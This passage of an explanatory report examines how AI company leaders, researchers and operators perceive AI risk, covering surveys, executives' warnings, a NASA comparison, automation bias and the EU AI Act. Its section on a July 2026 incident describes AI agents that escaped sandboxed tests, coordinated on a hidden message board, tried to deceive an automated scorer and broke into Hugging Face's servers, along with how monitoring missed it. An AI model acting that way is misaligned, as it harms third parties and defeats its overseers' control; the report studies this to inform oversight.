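| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified | 26 | 39 | 38 |
| Total | 45 | 70 | 72 |

The last two columns are the ones to compare, and they barely differ. In 2020 a quarter of the projects were doing something about safety, and more than half had published nothing that showed whether they were. Few projects openly dismissed the dangers, partly because of how the researchers classified mixed cases. A project that acknowledged some dangers and ridiculed others counted as moderate, and one that did safety work while calling the usual fears misguided counted as active.

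In 2017 Baum found corporate projects more likely to be active on safety than academic ones, which mostly described their goal as advancing knowledge. By 2020 the gap was small on a looser measure that counted projects as either active or moderate on safety. Nineteen of the 42 purely corporate projects (45%) met it, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones (38%). If one more of those 13 had met it, the academic share would have been higher than the corporate one. Projects differed more by stated goal, with 11 of the 20 purely humanitarian projects (55%) meeting the measure, compared with 4 of the 11 purely intellectual ones (36%).

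All of this describes what projects said in public. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that their figures may exaggerate the neglect of safety, since some teams may work on it without announcing it. The figures could also understate the neglect, because a company can add a paragraph about safety to its website with almost no effort. The count also gives every project equal weight, so one person's hobby project counts as much as DeepMind, which had more than 100 full-time staff.

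The field has changed a great deal since then. The survey left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models, unless they said they were trying to build AGI. Two of the four largest projects in 2020, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were trying to simulate brains. Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not exist yet. The researchers looked carefully for an AGI project at Alibaba and found none. Five years later, its chief executive was talking about superintelligence. The institute does not seem to have published a third survey. Outside groups now grade a handful of large companies on safety instead. These grades give more detail about each company but do not cover the many small ones.

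### What a leader's words prove

A warning is good evidence of fear only if someone without the fear would be unlikely to give it. Suppose a listener thinks a chief executive is equally likely to fear catastrophe or not, and that 90% of fearful executives would warn the public, as would 60% of the others, because a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one. Hearing a warning should raise the listener's estimate that the executive is afraid from 50% to only 60%. Now suppose that 40% of fearful executives would give up a valuable launch for safety's sake, but only 5% of the others would. Seeing an executive do so should raise the estimate to 89%. These percentages are invented, but they show why conduct can be much stronger evidence than speech.

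Many people think the warnings are marketing or lobbying. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude model, and LeCun accused the company of scaring everyone with dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, the economists' term for a company bending the rules to its own advantage. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on the people building AI, told Qureshi in a June 2026 interview that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it's just marketing. Landymore compared Altman's latest worries to a headline in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, because Altman runs one of the companies that could slow down.

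The early dates are evidence against this reading, because Altman had no AI model to sell in 2015 and neither did Amodei in 2016. Sun suggests asking people with different interests, such as academics, independent experts and politicians of both parties, and treating a danger as probably real when many of them agree. Hinton and Bengio have no product to promote and are at least as worried as any chief executive. Their agreement shows that the fear is reasonable, but not that a particular executive feels it.

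Lobbying is a better test of whether company leaders believe their warnings than tone is. A company that used warnings to burden competitors would welcome rules in general but resist those that bind itself, and OpenAI's record partly fits that pattern. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models. A month later Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften their AI law in ways that eased the company's obligations. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", but by September 2026 he was welcoming a federal safety framework. Brockman, who signed the November post on limits, was also a founding donor to Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The fund says it wants one national standard instead of many state laws. Its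 first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who has criticised the companies' lobbying.

A leader can also sincerely fear AI and build it anyway, because other considerations outweigh the fear. Amodei openly cites disease, poverty and authoritarian rivals. In confidential interviews, researchers at the leading labs gave Sun other reasons, including that AI will arrive whatever they do and that they want to secure their own future before it takes most jobs. A few influential people told her that they didn't much mind whether humans stayed in charge. Someone with that view could understand every argument that humans could lose control of AI, expect it to happen, and see no reason to prevent it.

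Musk's conduct in 2023 fits the same pattern. On March 22 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking every lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it, although he had registered xAI as a company in Nevada two weeks earlier. His fear of AI did not stop him from starting a company to develop it. He wasn't necessarily lying about the danger, since he may have thought he would develop AI more safely than his rivals.

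Anthropic is a better example of a company giving up a commercial advantage for safety. It had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, saying that it did not want to speed up a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 and took the lead in public attention and customers. Anthropic could not have known how much business it would lose by waiting, and it may have had commercial reasons to wait as well. But if it had talked about danger only to sell its product, it would have had a strong reason to release first.

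Anthropic's promise of November 2026 is harder to judge. The company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. The wait could grow longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. Parekh also reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which included a six-week delay to its next model. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't consider the announcement a serious sacrifice.

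Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer to slow down tiny. He compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI starts improving itself in earnest, so a 14-day wait for each would total 84 days.

A sincere leader in a race might offer this much and ask for a law that makes rivals wait too. An insincere leader might do the same, promising a large sacrifice on the condition that everyone else makes it, while trusting that the law will never pass. If a bill with a 60-day wait reached a vote, only the sincere leader would use money and political favours to get it passed, even if the final text hurt their own company more than its rivals.

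## How does awareness of the risk differ between researchers, engineers and businesspeople?

Anonymous surveys of thousands of researchers since 2023 suggest that people in companies and universities worry about catastrophe to much the same degree. The gap between specialists in AI safety and everyone else is much wider. Businesspeople's views are harder to judge because pollsters have seldom asked them about catastrophe. Chief executives have warned about it publicly, but those warnings are hard to separate from their companies' commercial interests, while researchers answering anonymously have less reason to misrepresent their views.

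### Tool or agent?

Field asked 111 AI experts what they believed about the dangers and which ideas they knew. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of the people emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Another 100 or so were doctoral students, and about 20 were LinkedIn connections. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, through which Field ran the survey.

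Most of those who replied (78%) thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field writes in the summary that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% knew the idea at least fairly well and about another 16% knew a little about it. The people who worried least tended to know the fewest safety concepts.

Field found two clusters of belief about AI. People who see it as a "controllable tool" think future systems will have no goals of their own, someone can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. They tend to want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. They tend to know the safety literature better and are more likely to work on safety, but less likely to work as engineers.

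The clusters divide respondents less cleanly than their names suggest. At least a fifth must have thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such risks were generally overstated, since 77% or 78% held the first view and 43% held the second.

The table gives each group's average agreement with some of Field's statements, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree".

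| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
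| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Academics and people in industry gave similar answers. The decimals in the averages suggest that only about 14 people from industry and 7 safety researchers rated these statements, so a difference of 0.3 between industry and academia could easily be due to chance. The safety researchers differed from everyone else by too much for chance to explain, though some of that difference comes from recruiting them through a safety fellowship. The industry group mixes engineers with researchers, so its answers can't show what engineers in particular think.

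Part of the disagreement is about how soon AGI will come. Field defined AGI as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, and only 27% of respondents thought existing methods could produce it. Someone who believes such a system is many decades away can accept every argument about its dangers and still have no reason to worry.

### Why few name extinction but many give it a 10% chance

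The two largest surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey emailed in June and July 2024 to 99,516 people who had written AI papers. It analyses 4,260 responses, from about 4% of the people contacted. (The stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.) More than three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

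The researchers asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe, and another 4.0% named alignment and control. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share naming existential risk was about the same in academia and industry.

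Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked for probabilities instead. They ran their survey in October 2023 for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues took part. That was 15% of those they reached. Each respondent received one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

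| Wording | Median answer | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

All respondents also estimated how good or bad the long-run effects would be if somebody built machines that could outdo people at every task, and 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction.

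The same person can easily give both kinds of answer. A researcher who sees fake political videos every week might also put the chance of extinction, some decades from now, at 10%. She would name the videos if a pollster asked for her greatest worry, and write 10% if asked for the probability of extinction. Grace and colleagues found this pattern within their own sample. When respondents rated eleven worrying scenarios, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh by the share of respondents who were extremely concerned.

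The imaginary researcher sees a 10% chance that AI kills all eight billion people. That amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which ought to trouble her more than fake videos. Perhaps, like most people, she worries more about what she can see. Or perhaps she doesn't firmly believe the 10% figure, and had never put a number on extinction until she opened the survey.

The median answers point towards the second explanation. Failing to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet people asked the narrower question gave a median of 10%, while those asked the broader one gave 5%. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. It is safer to read these numbers as "a real possibility" than as measurements of the risk.

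O'Donovan and colleagues call their 3% figure a corrective to the focus on extinction, but it counts only people who named extinction as their first worry. The survey had room for only one worry, so a researcher who thought extinction fairly likely but job losses worse would not appear in the 3%. The other 97% were therefore not necessarily dismissing the danger.

### Did the probability survey exaggerate concern?

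Several researchers think AI Impacts got alarming answers to its survey because the questions themselves were alarming. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to answer. He objected that some of them told respondents to assume somebody will build a machine better than people at everything. The question about long-run effects did include that assumption, but the three about extinction did not, and they drew slightly more pessimistic answers.

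Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. This is a better objection, since two people who both write 5% may be thinking of different events, such as a rogue AI system and a nuclear war that AI helped to start. Katja Grace, who led the survey, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it is unclear what respondents had in mind, and that many may not have meant literal extinction. She thinks the guesses are useful anyway, because people had often said that nobody who works in AI was worried, and a rough survey is enough to refute that.

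Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on AI's existential risks. Grace replies that such funding is easy to find, so she has little reason to please a particular donor. She adds that the team spent much of the money paying respondents $50 each, to attract people with no strong interest in the subject.

Survey results can depend heavily on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a talk at Harvard put the risk at 50.5% on average before it began, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers in Grace's survey. (The researchers' average is well above their median of 5% because a minority gave very high numbers.) The Harvard survey used slightly different wording and took place more than two years later, but most of the difference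 probably comes from who attends a talk about AI and extinction.

Grace's survey had a response rate of 15%, so the same problem could in theory distort her results. About 58% of her respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If every researcher who ignored the survey would have given a lower chance, the true share would be under 9%. Such a complete split is very unlikely, because the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The median was 5% both for all respondents and for those who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for the subject can't have produced the overall figure.

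Estimates of small probabilities may also depend on how the question is asked. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace discusses, people's estimates of the chance of extinction fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who means one in a million would naturally write 0% or 1%, and that many respondents wrote 10% or more. Still, if a change of format can shift one group's answers that far, the difference between 5% and 10% is too unreliable to base a policy on.

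Both surveys are now old, and opinion has probably moved since. Grace wrote in 2025 that results from a 2024 round were coming soon, but AI Impacts does not seem to have released them. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development. When Grace's team asked in 2023 what speed of progress would make people most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one. The questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but the apparent rise in support for slowing down is consistent with the alarm that followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

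### Inside the companies

Grace and colleagues found that industry researchers and academics gave the same median estimate, 5%, on the extinction questions, which counts against the idea that working at a company makes people complacent. Industry researchers gave slightly higher odds to an extremely good outcome (12.75% against 10%). People in industry were also less likely to respond, so their median is less certain. However, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI and to name hype as their greatest worry (7%, compared with 4% in universities).

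"Industry" in these surveys covers everyone from researchers at frontier companies to people who sort photographs for an online shop. Frontier staff may be more worried than the rest. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the researchers at frontier companies that it would lead to explosive growth in what AI can do, though 25 interviews can't measure opinion across the field.

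The employees' letter of July 2026 supports the same conclusion. It drew more than 1,300 signatures, including those of senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). But the signatures don't show how many colleagues saw no danger, or how many were worried but afraid to sign.

Awareness may also differ between companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to TechSpot. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but feel they must win the race because nobody else will act responsibly. He also thought senior employees were more worried than junior ones. These are one person's impressions, and he was in a public dispute with the industry. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference among researchers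 generally. In their survey, 56% of researchers with more than 10,000 citations gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents.

There is much less survey evidence on executives. Fortune (2023) reports that, of 119 chief executives polled at an invitation-only Yale summit in June 2023, 34% said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within ten years and 8% said within five, while 58% said it could never happen and they were "not worried". According to Futurism, 42% also called the risk overblown. The group included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, so the poll is far better evidence about businesses that buy AI than about those that build it. It also asked about potential rather than probability, so someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could honestly have agreed.

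In 2025 the software company Dataiku paid Harris Poll to survey 500 chief executives in Europe and the United States. Fortune (2025) reports that 74% thought they could lose their jobs within two years if they failed to show measurable business gains from AI. Dataiku sells AI software, so it had an interest in that answer. The poll did not measure concern about catastrophe, but it suggests that when AI risk comes up, many executives think of the danger of adopting AI too slowly.

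No published survey seems to have asked researchers, working engineers and executives the same question about catastrophe, or to have included boards of directors. The 42% of chief executives at Yale can't be directly compared with the 47% of researchers who gave extinction at least a 10% chance, because the executives were judging whether something could happen within a decade and the researchers were judging how likely it was at any time.

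### The gap at NASA

The classic comparison between engineers and managers comes from spaceflight. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight as high as about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011 and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68 flights.

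Feynman relied on conversations rather than a formal survey, but in one of them he asked three engineers and their manager to estimate the same risk, which nobody seems to have done for AI. In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?*, he recalls giving each of them a sheet of paper and asking for the chance that an engine failure would cut a flight short. Two of the engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200, and the third wrote 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he couldn't quantify it, but when Feynman pressed him, he settled on 1 in 100,000.

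O'Donovan and colleagues cite a theory from the sociology of technology that would explain this. According to the theory, the people closest to a technology see its faults and are unsure of it, while those one step removed, such as managers, see mostly the finished product and are more confident. O'Donovan and colleagues say their survey supports the theory, but the support is weak because the survey compared researchers with the British public rather than with managers.

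AI companies may not repeat NASA's pattern, because several of their leaders sound more worried than a typical researcher. Musk puts the chance of annihilation at 20%, four times the median in Grace's survey, and Coxon saw more concern at the top than below. The pattern may be stronger in companies that use AI but don't build it, where executives hear about it mainly from the people selling it, but nobody has measured that.

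The NASA engineers also had better evidence than AI researchers have. Feynman mentions a safety officer who had studied nearly 2,900 rocket flights and found 121 failures, about 1 in 24. There is no comparable record for superintelligent systems, so if AI engineers and their managers turned out to disagree about the risk by a factor of a thousand, nobody could use past failure rates to check which group was closer to the truth.

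An AI company could easily repeat Feynman's exercise by having its engineers, managers and directors anonymously estimate the same probability and comparing the results. A large gap between the groups would show that they were not talking to each other, whichever was right.

### Is a lack of concern a sign of ignorance?

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' confidence in the shuttle. They may have exaggerated its safety to keep the money coming, or they may have sincerely believed it was safe because the engineers' doubts had never reached them. Only the second explanation involves ignorance, and Field suggests a similar one for AI, that scepticism about the danger may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

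Some of Field's results fit that. Among people who knew "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn an AI system off, compared with 41% of the rest. Among people who knew instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AI systems to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it. The theory is supposed to change these beliefs. Someone who hasn't come across the coffee argument from the first section might well think an off switch is enough.

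But the overall relationship is weak. The correlation between being familiar with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The way participants were recruited could have produced much of this correlation.

A small group of specialists can make it look as if knowledge and worry go together throughout the field. Suppose that familiarity with the theory and concern are uncorrelated among 90 ordinary researchers, and that ten people from a safety fellowship join them who are on average two standard deviations more familiar and one and a half more concerned. The correlation across all 100 people is then about 0.21. The gap in familiarity is invented, but the gap in concern is close to the one in Field's table.

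Even a real correlation would not show the cause. Reading about AI risk might make people worried, or worried people might read more about it. Both could also come from their surroundings, since a doctoral student whose friends work on alignment will pick up the vocabulary and the worry from them. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median 9% chance of extinction, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it, but they warn that people may think about a danger because it already concerns them.

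Field ran a small experiment that could have shown whether learning about AI risk makes people more concerned. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that avoided both AGI and existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. One might have expected a larger rise if ignorance were the main obstacle and easy to correct. But only 87 people reached this stage, and each read for less than five minutes, which is seldom enough to change someone's view of a whole technology.

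In a 2022 forecasting tournament organised by Karger and colleagues, specialists exchanged arguments for months with superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. At the end the groups were still far apart. Grace and colleagues quote the median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 as 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The superforecasters may have been wrong, but after months of argument they almost certainly knew the case for concern. Thorstad is a similar case.

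People who worry about AI can also be accused of ignorance. When Grace's team asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others, and that the safety researchers were particularly weak on its harder concepts. A sceptical engineer could conclude that people fear AI because they don't know how it works, with about as much justification as Field has for the opposite conclusion.

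Recognising a term also doesn't show that someone understands the danger. In Field's survey, 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation, although most respondents barely knew the theory that predicts them. Some had presumably come up with the idea themselves or got it from films. A questionnaire would measure ignorance better if respondents had to describe the argument they reject in terms its supporters would accept, and worried respondents had to do the same for the best reply. A manager who passed and still wasn't afraid would understand the safety researchers' argument but disagree with it, while one who could describe only a robot from a film would have something to learn, whether or not the danger is real.

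## Do the people who run and use AI systems know what can go wrong?

The first people to use a new AI model are usually employees of the company that built it. They test it and use it for coding and research, and their version can be more dangerous than the one customers eventually get. At a briefing in Washington on September 29, 2026, Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank that studies AI policy, said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan thought the missing safeguards might have contributed to recent incidents, though he did not name a particular one. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Chan and his colleague Sam Manning had come to present a paper about a future risk, but spent most of the briefing on what was already going wrong.

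Companies sometimes leave safeguards off on purpose. Testers who want to know how much damage a model could do in a cyberattack need a version that will try, because they learn little about its abilities if it refuses. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that in preliminary experiments, the standard instructions and software for customers' coding agents reduced the agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task to less than 1% of its earlier level. Staff who run a model without these safeguards are therefore using something far less restrained than the product they know.

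### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an AI agent tries to develop a working attack from a known software weakness. One model was a research prototype that only a few employees used. The company had trained it to be "highly persistent and diligent in its work", according to CyberScoop. Between July 11 and July 13, agents running on both models broke into Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI found out a week later.

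The staff expected each agent to work alone in a sealed environment with no direct internet access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

The staff also gave the agents tasks that may have had no solution. The test's creators had suspected that some were impossible, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. A model trained to persist may look for another way to get credit for an impossible task instead of giving up.

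OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice that something was wrong.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
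| July 5 | After a shared service crashed, responders found an unauthorised user and signs of administrator-level control | They took the service offline, fixed the weakness and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged more unusual activity | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
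| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | They told Hugging Face, and OpenAI went public the next day |

Some staff therefore knew about the message board weeks before the attack. But in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know it existed or understand what the agents' messages meant. It is unclear why nobody told them.

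The lack of thinking about misalignment is clearest in the response of July 5 and 6. The responders withdrew a shared password, blocked the route they had found and reported the weakness to the software's maker. This was good security work, but it treated the problem only as a gap in security. Someone thinking about misalignment would have asked why the agents were trying to get out, and whether they would try again. By July 8, the day after testing resumed, agents had found another way onto the internet. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams.

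The staff had some excuse. Models in training cheat so often that another odd trick may not have looked alarming. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation, so an engineer on call in June had no precedent to go by. The number of harmless alerts the same team had handled that month is also unknown, and it matters a good deal in judging whether letting the run continue was careless.

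The best evidence of what the agents intended was the reasoning they wrote out as text, where they openly described trying to deceive the test's automated scorer. But OpenAI's automated monitoring of such reasoning had focused on the coding agents its employees used, not on research tests. The company believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

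People could not have done this job by reading everything. At ten seconds a message, one person would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read just the board. METR sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". So people who oversee AI agents on this scale are likely to depend on other AI systems to find out what is happening.

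OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor detects worrying behaviour, and it pages someone at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. In June a run continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it, but an engineer who can't work out what the agents are doing should now stop them. The person on call needs less understanding under the new rule, which is sensible if few people have it. The company is also specifying who has the authority to pause or end a test.

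Most of this account comes from OpenAI. METR took no payment, but OpenAI chose the period METR could examine, and the inquiry did not cover the company's response. METR also admits that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its wording. According to the AP reporter Kelvin Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI has since dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom says the stated reason was how he communicated with METR. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the instructions its researchers gave the agents, so outsiders can't know whether anyone had told the agents to stay within bounds.

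The two investigations even differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The difference matters to an operator because hiding the answers better might have stopped agents that were looking for solutions, but would not have stopped agents that were trying to fool the scorer.

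Other operators missed similar problems that year. Gioino notes that Anthropic's Claude models broke into three companies during tests that lacked the public versions' safety monitoring. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

### Why people go along with a machine that is wrong

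Outside the AI companies, operators are more likely to be doctors, clerks or bank analysts using a finished product that gives advice. They are often the final safeguard, expected to catch the machine's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it, weakens that safeguard. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

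*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated mammograms correctly.

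| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases when the AI's advice was wrong. The researchers made up the AI system and chose its error rate, so these figures can't be used to predict how many mistakes a hospital would see.

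A more recent experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the system's estimate 67 times. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. The radiologists' figures cover only the cases with wrong advice, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Time pressure did not make the pathologists change correct answers to wrong ones more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

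Automation bias may be weaker among people who care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while all four of the others used experts doing their own kind of work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which doctors' notes were much the same whether or not a chatbot had prepared the consultation. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but weaker evidence that they would notice a serious error, because the trial did not plant any.

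Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. People were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, or when they already liked AI. An operator will presumably overrule a system less often if that means filling in three forms rather than pressing a button.

At OpenAI in June, the monitoring tool correctly raised the alarm, but the people who investigated decided that the test could continue. Automation bias does not explain what happened. Teaching those people to distrust machines would not have helped, and might have made them more likely to dismiss the alert. Operators need to know which machine to doubt, which in that case was the agent being tested.

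### What European law requires operators to know

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed attempt to require by law that operators understand their AI systems. It calls a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally a "deployer", and an organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market a "provider". Three of its articles concern what these people must know.

Article 4 covers AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. It applies to providers and deployers of all kinds of AI system, but lawmakers have weakened it. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since July 27, 2026, when amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force, they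 have only had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the amendments also added a sentence saying nobody has to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual.

Suppose a bank sends its staff a training video and half of them play it without listening. A regulator could have asked under the old wording whether the staff had learned enough, but the bank can now cite the video as evidence that it complied.

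In the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council explained that they relaxed the duty because a strict one did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small firms in particular. This is a fair point about a hairdresser with a booking chatbot, but it is less convincing for a hospital or a large AI company, and the new wording relaxes the duty for them as well.

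Articles 14 and 26 are stricter but apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or that form part of a medical device. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it. The article also names automation bias as something overseers should be able to stay aware of. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because an overseer who sees a danger also needs permission to stop the system.

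The Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For now, only the softened Article 4 is in force of the three.

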